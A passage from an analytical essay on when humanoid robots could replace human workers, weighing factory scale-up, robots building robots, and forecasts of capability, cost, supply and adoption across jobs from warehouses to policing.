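Much of the delay probably comes from a lack of good decisions, though there is disagreement about how much. A company with thousands of excellent engineers for every part could find substitutes for scarce gears, spot faults sooner and plan all its factories at once. Production doesn't always have to wait for large new plants either. Drone makers in Ukraine started in small workshops and grew to make more than 2 million drones a year.

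But some steps take time no matter how good the planning is. Workers have to pour foundations, machine tools have to cut metal, and engineers have to run a gear for months to learn whether it lasts that long. Going from 50,000 robots a year to a billion is a 20,000-fold increase. If the fastest new factory takes six months to build, only two rounds of building fit in a year. Kokotajlo's estimate therefore requires superintelligence to shorten the physical work or to make nearly all the robots in existing factories. Nobody has tested either possibility, and a 20,000-fold increase in a year seems much less likely than the speed-up Todd describes.

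### Robots that build robots

The Epoch forecasts leave out the robots' own labour. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, examines what happens when robots can do all the work of making more robots. Robots would run every part of a network of factories, mines and machines that together produced more robots, rather than each robot copying itself. The new robots could then build more factories, which would make more robots.

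Forethought describes three stages:

1. AI directs human workers. Cameras and microphones let it advise each person in real time, and it also plans the work of whole companies. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold, because workers would be twice as productive and companies three times as well run, and twice as many people would do manual work.
2. Robots replace the human workers and run the factories themselves.
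3. Very small machines build things from tiny parts. Small machines can work and multiply faster, as bacteria do, so the number of machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

The first two stages matter most for the next few decades, and their speed depends on how long the first doublings take. Forethought estimates this in two ways. The first estimate is based on American manufacturers, which produce about half the value of their buildings and machines each year. At that rate, they would need about two years to produce goods worth as much as those buildings and machines, though better management by AI could shorten that. The second estimate is based on how soon a robot could earn back its price. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year would take five months, but adding the cost of new factories lengthens this to a year or two.

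The second method assumes a robot that works day and night and is twice as productive as an average worker. A robot working at 40% of human speed for 20 hours a day would do only as much as one worker on $40,000 a year and would take two and a half years to earn $100,000. The note also gives the first doubling time as about one year in one place and "a few years" in another.

Growth would then speed up, because companies get better at making things the more they make. Forethought guesses that the number of robots would have to double one to five times before the rate of growth doubled. Going from a million robots to a billion requires ten doublings. If the growth rate doubled after every three of them, and the first doubling took one year, the total would be about 5.4 years, compared with ten years at a constant growth rate. The first three doublings, from one million to eight million robots,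 would take three years, more than half of the total. The next three would take a year and a half, and the last four less than a year. If the first doubling took three years instead of one, the total would be about 16 years.

Robots would probably add little at first, while factories can still hire enough people. Replacing those workers with slow robots doesn't make a factory much faster, although robots could keep it running at night. Robot labour would matter more once companies had trouble finding workers. Tesla and Figure both plan to use robots on their own production lines, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, but assembling robots from finished parts is only the last step in making them.

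The loop would speed up fully only if robots could do every step. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, the same number of people could make at most ten times as many robots. A single machine that was hard to make could also limit production. Even if robots could assemble other robots perfectly, they would still have to wait for reducers if nobody could quickly make more of the machines that cut the gears. Mines, power stations and building permits could hold up growth too, and voters might not want so much growth within a few years.

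## When robots could replace workers: the forecasts

Somebody who predicts that robots will replace warehouse workers by 2030 could mean any of four things:

1. Capability: a robot can do the job reliably without help.
2. Cost: the robot does the job for less than a person's wage.
3. Supply: factories have built enough robots for the employers who want them.
4. Adoption: employers choose to use the robots, and the law lets them.

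Robots can replace workers at scale only once all four have happened. If each had an even chance of happening by 2032, and the four were independent, the chance of all four by then would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. But they are linked, because useful robots attract buyers and investment, so the chance would be higher than 6%, though no more than 50%. People who treat a forecast of what robots will be able to do as a forecast of job losses will usually expect the losses too early.

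### When robots will be able to do the work

Most public forecasts are about what robots will be able to do. In April 2026 Metaculus, a website that scores people on the accuracy of their predictions, launched a series of robotics questions with Epoch AI. Anyone can take part, and forecasters have no obvious incentive to favour a particular answer. Each date in the table is the forecasters' median, so they think the event is as likely to happen before that date as after it.

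| What the robot must do | Forecast | When people made it | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a kindergartner at building with LEGO | March 2027 | October 2025 | 219 |
| Learn new tasks from video and cost under $20,000 | 74% before 2030 | July 2026 | 112 |
| Assemble IKEA furniture on its own | November 2029 | October 2026 | 32 |
| Build a personal computer on its own | February 2030 | October 2026 | 23 |
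| Build a small house on its own | August 2032 | October 2026 | 16 |
| Do general household work reliably | August 2032 | October 2025 | 53 |

Metaculus's 74% forecast is mostly about whether robots can learn from video, because the price condition is easier to meet. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* that Unitree already sells a humanoid for $13,500. A robot could learn a task from video and still fail at it half the time. The forecast probability was 45% in October 2025. One reason forecasters give for a high probability is Physical Intelligence's π0.7, which came out in April 2026.

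The questions with few forecasters deserve less trust. Between June and October 2026, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer on their own?* moved six months earlier, while the number of forecasters rose from 19 to 23. Metaculus forecasters also expect robots to assemble furniture slightly before they build computers, although Rivière and Denain graded furniture assembly as the less advanced of the two. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that mostly uses play money, were a little more doubtful about furniture, giving a 40% chance in November 2025 to *Robot assembles IKEA furniture using printed instructions, before 2030?*

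Manifold also has the most demanding definition of a household robot. To count in *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st, 2030?*, a robot has to do at least five complete chores in a variety of homes, including ones with several floors. It can take up to five times as long as a person but must not fail more than 5% of the time, and independent reviews or case studies have to document the results. There is no price limit, so the forecast covers only capability. Traders put the probability at 49% in December 2025, down from 67% that January.

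That 49% looks high. In its 30 test homes, Figure's robot had almost nine times the question's maximum failure rate, even though it was tested on only three fairly narrow tasks. Metaculus forecasters are more cautious about a similar question. Their median is August 2032, and the middle half of their forecast runs from April 2029 to June 2038.

Forecasters expect robots that have to handle people to take much longer. On a Metaculus (2024) question about when a robot will be able to change a baby's nappy, the median forecast was July 2041, about nine years later than the median for general household work.

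### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks has published predictions with dates since January 2018 and checks them every year. Most take the form "no earlier than". Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, reviewed them in the summer of 2026:

| Prediction | Earliest date | Brooks's view in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | 2030 | Still open, and he hopes for 2040 at the latest |
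| An expensive robot can get around almost any American home | 2030 | In danger of proving too optimistic |
| An affordable robot can do the same | 2035 | In danger of proving too optimistic |
| A robot physically helps elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | "Much further away" |
| A robot carries a parcel from a vehicle through the front door | 2028 | It will take a lot longer |

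A prediction of this form can fail only if the technology arrives before the predicted date, so someone who chooses distant dates will have a good record without knowing much. Brooks's predictions are more useful because his dates weren't very distant. In 2018 he thought that robots that could help elderly people might be ten years away, and eight years later he knew of no robot that could reliably do even one of the tasks involved.

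Brooks also wrote that the "homes" in humanoid videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways. A few weeks later Figure published its test in 30 rented homes, which weakens this objection. But the robot did not have to get around a whole house with stairs, clutter and people in the way, which is what his prediction requires.

In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks expects the hands of deployed robots to remain far worse than human hands beyond 2036. He also expects walking humanoids to stay too dangerous to work close to people unless engineers find new mechanical designs. Agility plans to start selling Digit 5, which is meant to work without a safety fence, by the end of 2027, and that would test this second prediction.

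### What surveys of experts can tell us

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents the fourth survey, from December 2024. The researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). This forecast includes physical work and depends on cost as well as capability.

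The survey's forecast for when machines could take over every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than its forecast for every task. The two dates should be about the same, because occupations consist of tasks, and a machine that does every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every occupation. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of actual job losses, which would be delayed by slow adoption, but AI Impacts says the reason for the gap is unclear.

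The answers have also shifted quickly:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents, so a small sample doesn't explain the changes. The forecasts also depend on how analysts process the answers. Respondents give a few years and probabilities, and analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement.

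The 2024 survey had a 10% response rate and sampled people who publish at AI conferences, few of whom need to know how long robot parts such as gearboxes last. This makes it poor evidence about when robots will work on building sites, though it is reasonable evidence that AI researchers now expect progress sooner than they did in 2022.

Another well-known forecast doesn't cover robots. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported that the median expert expects artificial general intelligence by 2050, if it arrives this century. The institute defines this as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every "primarily non-physical occupation", so it could exist while people still do all physical work, such as plumbing. It may also cost up to five times as much to run as human labour, so 2050 is not a forecast of when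 machines would become cheaper than even office workers.

### When robots will cost less than people

Cost forecasts usually concern the robot rather than the work it does. Lichtenberg reports that Bank of America estimates the parts for a Chinese humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025 and will cost less than $17,000 by 2030. Western robots still at the pilot stage cost $90,000 to $100,000 each to produce because their parts are far more expensive.

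Halving the price of UBTech's Walker S2 would cut the cost of its work by only about a third, from $44 to about $29 per human-equivalent hour, if the other assumptions behind the estimate stayed the same. If the robot also reached UBTech's target of 80% of human speed, the cost would fall to about $14, well below the $20 wage at Schaeffler.

Humanoids could therefore become cheaper than people for simple factory work around 2030, but only if the bank's cost forecast and UBTech's target both come true. This date is calculated from two optimistic inputs, and nobody seems to have published a careful forecast of when humanoids will become cheaper than people for any particular job.

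Rene Haas, chief executive of the chip designer Arm, predicted in December 2025 that AI-controlled machines would automate "large sections" of factory work within five to ten years. He didn't define "large sections", and Arm would profit from the chips those machines need.

### When enough robots will exist

Bank of America expects annual shipments of humanoids to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030. The 2030 figure is a little below the 1.5 to 3 million a year that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable after a surge in demand. But the 2026 figure already looks doubtful. Counterpoint counted about 38,000 shipments in the first nine months, so reaching 90,000 would take more than 50,000 in the last three, over three times the third-quarter total. If the Chinese industry committee's higher count is correct, the forecast will be much easier to meet.

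The bank's forecast for 2025 was more accurate. *The $15 billion bet* (Buntz, 2025) reports that the bank predicted 18,000 shipments, and Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16,000. But the forecast covered only one year, part of which had passed when Buntz cited it.

The bank also forecasts that people will own 3 billion humanoids by 2060, about 62% of them in homes. Sales would have to rise by about 23% a year for 30 years, to more than 600 million annually, to reach that total if robots lasted ten years and sales grew at a steady rate after 2030. That growth rate is far below today's, but the forecast depends on the bold assumption that billions of people will want a humanoid and be able to afford one. Banks also have a commercial reason to interest their clients in a new industry.

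Forecasts of humanoid robot sales differ widely. Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) covers only humanoids for domestic work. In October 2025, its 23 forecasters expected total sales of 3.47 million before 2031. Bank of America's figures for 2026 and 2030 cover humanoids of every kind, but they imply a total of only about 2.4 million over those five years if shipments grow steadily.

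The bank's figure seems closer to the truth, because household robots must become much more reliable before millions of people would buy one. A total of one million humanoids produced is a safer forecast. In April 2025, traders put the probability at 79% in the market *Will 1M humanoid robots be manufactured before 2033?*, and under the bank's forecast the total would pass a million in 2029.

In October 2026, 21 Metaculus forecasters gave a 60% chance that some state or organisation would launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031. Such a project would get enough robots built sooner, but it wouldn't make them capable of the work.

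### When employers and the law will let them in

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) lists safety rules and social acceptance among the conditions for using robots, along with cost and technical ability. Driverless taxis show how much these conditions can matter. Brooks reports that Waymo served five major American cities in 2025, years after its first driverless rides, and planned to reach ten in 2026. Its cars still rely on people who give them instructions remotely. In May 2026 the company stopped using freeways after several safety incidents.

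Electric cars are a clearer example of slow adoption, because they work and buyers can get one without waiting. They made up less than 8.5% of American car sales in 2025, according to Brooks. They have spread much faster in China. The speed of adoption depends on prices, government policy and what buyers already own.

Brooks argues that a technology takes decades, essentially a human lifetime, to spread widely enough to reshape the world economy. Robots that can use existing doors, tools and shelves may spread faster, since employers wouldn't have to rebuild anything. His estimate is more plausible for robots that need new safety rules, insurance and repair services. ISO's first standard for balancing robots is due around May 2028 and covers only workplaces that restrict public access. No comparable date exists for a standard covering homes or streets.

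The investment bank Macquarie predicts in *Are we turning a corner on the humanoid robot age* that humanoids will start to take over repetitive or dangerous factory tasks between now and the mid-2030s. It expects them to enter households between the late 2030s and the 2050s. Lichtenberg similarly describes the household humanoid as "a 2040s story". People who sell parts for robots tend to be more optimistic. A manager at RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, told Buntz that many homes will have a humanoid, but probably not until 2030.

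Few forecasts address jobs directly. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting. The economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. If that happened, they expected the share of American adults who work or look for work to fall from about 62% to 59.3% by 2030.

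By 2050, the experts expected the share to fall to 55% in the rapid scenario. They attributed only about half of this decline, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. They evidently think most people would keep working for decades even with very capable machines, either because adoption would be slow or because people would find other work. In Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers*, forecasters list factors including robot leasing, which could speed up replacement, and unions, which could delay it.

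### How earlier forecasts turned out

Elon Musk's targets for Tesla's Optimus have been much too optimistic. In January 2025 he told investors that Tesla's internal plan was to build about 10,000 robots that year, and that he expected at least several thousand. Tesla shipped at most a few hundred. He now aims to sell Optimus to the public by the end of 2027, but warns that the rollout will be "agonizingly slow". In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus expected American consumers to be able to buy one in May 2029.

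In June 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave Tesla only a 10% chance of making 1,000 identical autonomous humanoid robots before 2028 (*Will Tesla mass produce humanoid robots*). Tesla has since started a production line intended to make a million robots a year, so 10% now looks too low, although the robots also have to work without a person steering them.

Counterpoint predicted that warehouses, car makers and other manufacturers would account for 72% of humanoid installations by 2027. According to its own figures, factories and warehouses received about 18% of shipments in the first half of 2026, so their share would have to quadruple by the end of 2027 to match the forecast.

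AI100's *Home Robots 2030 (Annotated)*, from 2016, described signs that the slow growth of home robots would change over the next fifteen years, partly because of powerful, cheap phone chips. It was right about the chips but too hopeful about the robots. People now buy tens of millions of robot vacuum cleaners a year, but 1X's $20,000 household humanoid was still going to need employees to steer it remotely for some tasks, according to an article reposted by Robust AI, Brooks's company.

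Robots completed most of Holson's household challenges much sooner than he expected, so his mistake was the opposite of Musk's. This makes sense because Holson was predicting when a robot would first complete a task, while Musk was predicting when thousands of robots would be built and working. Researchers need only one good attempt to complete a challenge, but a factory needs parts, repairs and a high success rate every day. This suggests that robots may keep gaining new skills sooner than experts expect, while companies take longer than they promise to put large fleets to work.

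### Whether AI research will speed up robotics

The main argument for earlier dates is that AI will soon do much of the work of AI researchers. Robots' weakest point is their software, especially its ability to handle new places and objects. If AI systems improve that software much faster than people can, robots might become capable within a few years even if their hardware hardly changes.

AI could clearly speed up some of the work of developing robots. It can write training code, compare model designs, label recordings and build more realistic simulators. It can also propose thousands of shapes for a gear or a robot hand and reject most of them in simulation before anyone builds one. Thousands of copies of an AI can work on such problems at once, given enough computing power.

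How much this helps depends on whether robots need better learning methods or better data. A person can learn to fold a towel from a few demonstrations, so it must be possible to learn the skill from very little new data, and AI researchers might discover how. But that person has spent years touching things. If robots need a similar record of touch, people or machines have to collect it in the real world. Figure's test in 30 homes is evidence that data matters, because the improvement came from recordings of human behaviour, not from a better model design.

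Physical work limits the total gain even if AI does its own part instantly. Let s be the share of development time that AI can speed up and k the factor by which it does so. Development as a whole then becomes faster by

1 / (1 − s + s / k)

For example, suppose a new robot takes 24 months to develop, half for software and design and half for prototypes and trials. If AI did the first half ten times as fast, the project would take 13.2 months, making it about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, the other half would still take 12 months, so the project would be twice as fast. If software and design took 80% of the time, the same tenfold speedup would make the project about 3.6 times as fast. Nobody has measured what share of a humanoid's development time goes to software and design.

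Using more robots can shorten some physical tests. Proving a humanoid safe by factory standards takes 3 million hours of operation. A fleet of 100 robots working 20 hours a day would log those hours in just over four years, while 10,000 robots would take 15 days. A company could therefore finish this test quickly if it could afford a large fleet and had somewhere safe to run it.

Wear tests, by contrast, take just as long with a thousand gearboxes as with one. Running a gearbox nonstop for 15,000 hours takes 1.7 years. Engineers can increase the load to wear it out sooner, but then they have to show that the extra load causes the same kind of damage as normal use.

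Rapid software progress can make certification harder. If a company replaces its robot's control software every month, the hours it logged with the old version are weaker evidence about the new one. AI can draft a safety case or a standard in minutes, but the 89 countries that vote on ISO's draft will still want time to read it. Hospitals, employers and police forces may want to see a robot work for a year before they trust it.

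The most extreme version of the argument extends beyond AI research to a self-sufficient AI, which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Such an AI would have its own factories, mines, chip plants and robots and could keep growing without human labour. An AI that is brilliant at research would start with none of these, so it would first have to get people to build the robots, or direct the few that exist.

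AI research will therefore probably bring the capability date forward more than the other three. It should help most with jobs like sorting parcels, where a robot can practise millions of times and mistakes do little harm, and least with jobs that involve physical contact with people, because simulation is poor and trials are dangerous. Denain and Rivière don't include AI-directed production in their supply forecasts, so their dates would be too late if it happened. Metaculus forecasters can already take it into account, so subtracting years from their dates would count the same effect twice.

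### Dates for different jobs

The dates below come from the forecasts and company plans with the clearest definitions. Most are for when robots could do the work, so replacement at scale would come later.

| Job | Obstacle that decides the date | Dates the sources support |
|---|---|---|
| Loading parts at a fixed station | Speed, and therefore cost | Limited use now, UBTech's 80% productivity target for 2027, "large sections" of factory work by 2030–2035 (Arm's chief executive) |
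| Moving boxes in a warehouse | Working safely without fences | Use behind barriers now, fence-free sales by the end of 2027 (Agility's plan) |
| Assembling varied products | Tight insertions and unfamiliar models | Late 2029 for furniture, early 2030 for a computer (Metaculus) |
| Delivering parcels through the front door | Steps, doors and clutter | Not before 2028, probably much later (Brooks) |
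| Household chores | Reliability in unfamiliar homes | Capability between 2029 and 2038 (Metaculus), wide use from the late 2030s to the 2050s (Macquarie) |
| Physical care | Safe contact with a person's body | Not before 2028, probably much later (Brooks), 2041 for changing a nappy (Metaculus) |
| Building sites | Tools, long plans and a place that changes every day | 2032 for a small house (Metaculus), no clear forecast of cost or adoption |
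| Directing traffic and patrolling | Unusual situations and legal authority | Helping officers now, no clear date for replacing them |
| Controlling a crowd | Using force safely on moving people, and judging when to use it | No forecast |

The forecast date for when robots could replace workers on building sites is especially uncertain. It comes from 16 people, and a robot that can build one small house may still be slow, expensive or unable to renovate an old house.

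Nobody seems to have published a forecast of when robots could hold a police line, guide a dense crowd to safety or arrest someone in it. The closest forecasts concern war. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 40% chance that some country's armed forces would deploy at least 5,000 four-legged robots in an active conflict zone before 2031. They gave a 25% chance that Russia or Ukraine would deploy a million unmanned ground vehicles in a single year before 2031, but neither event would require a robot to hold a person without injuring them.

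The nappy forecast is closer to the physical problem of detaining people, because the robot has to handle a moving body gently. But a baby weighs a few kilograms and can't fight back, and there is no crowd pressing in. If 2041 is a reasonable date for robots that change nappies, robots that can safely detain a struggling adult in a crowd would probably come later. A government that didn't care about safety could use robots much sooner.
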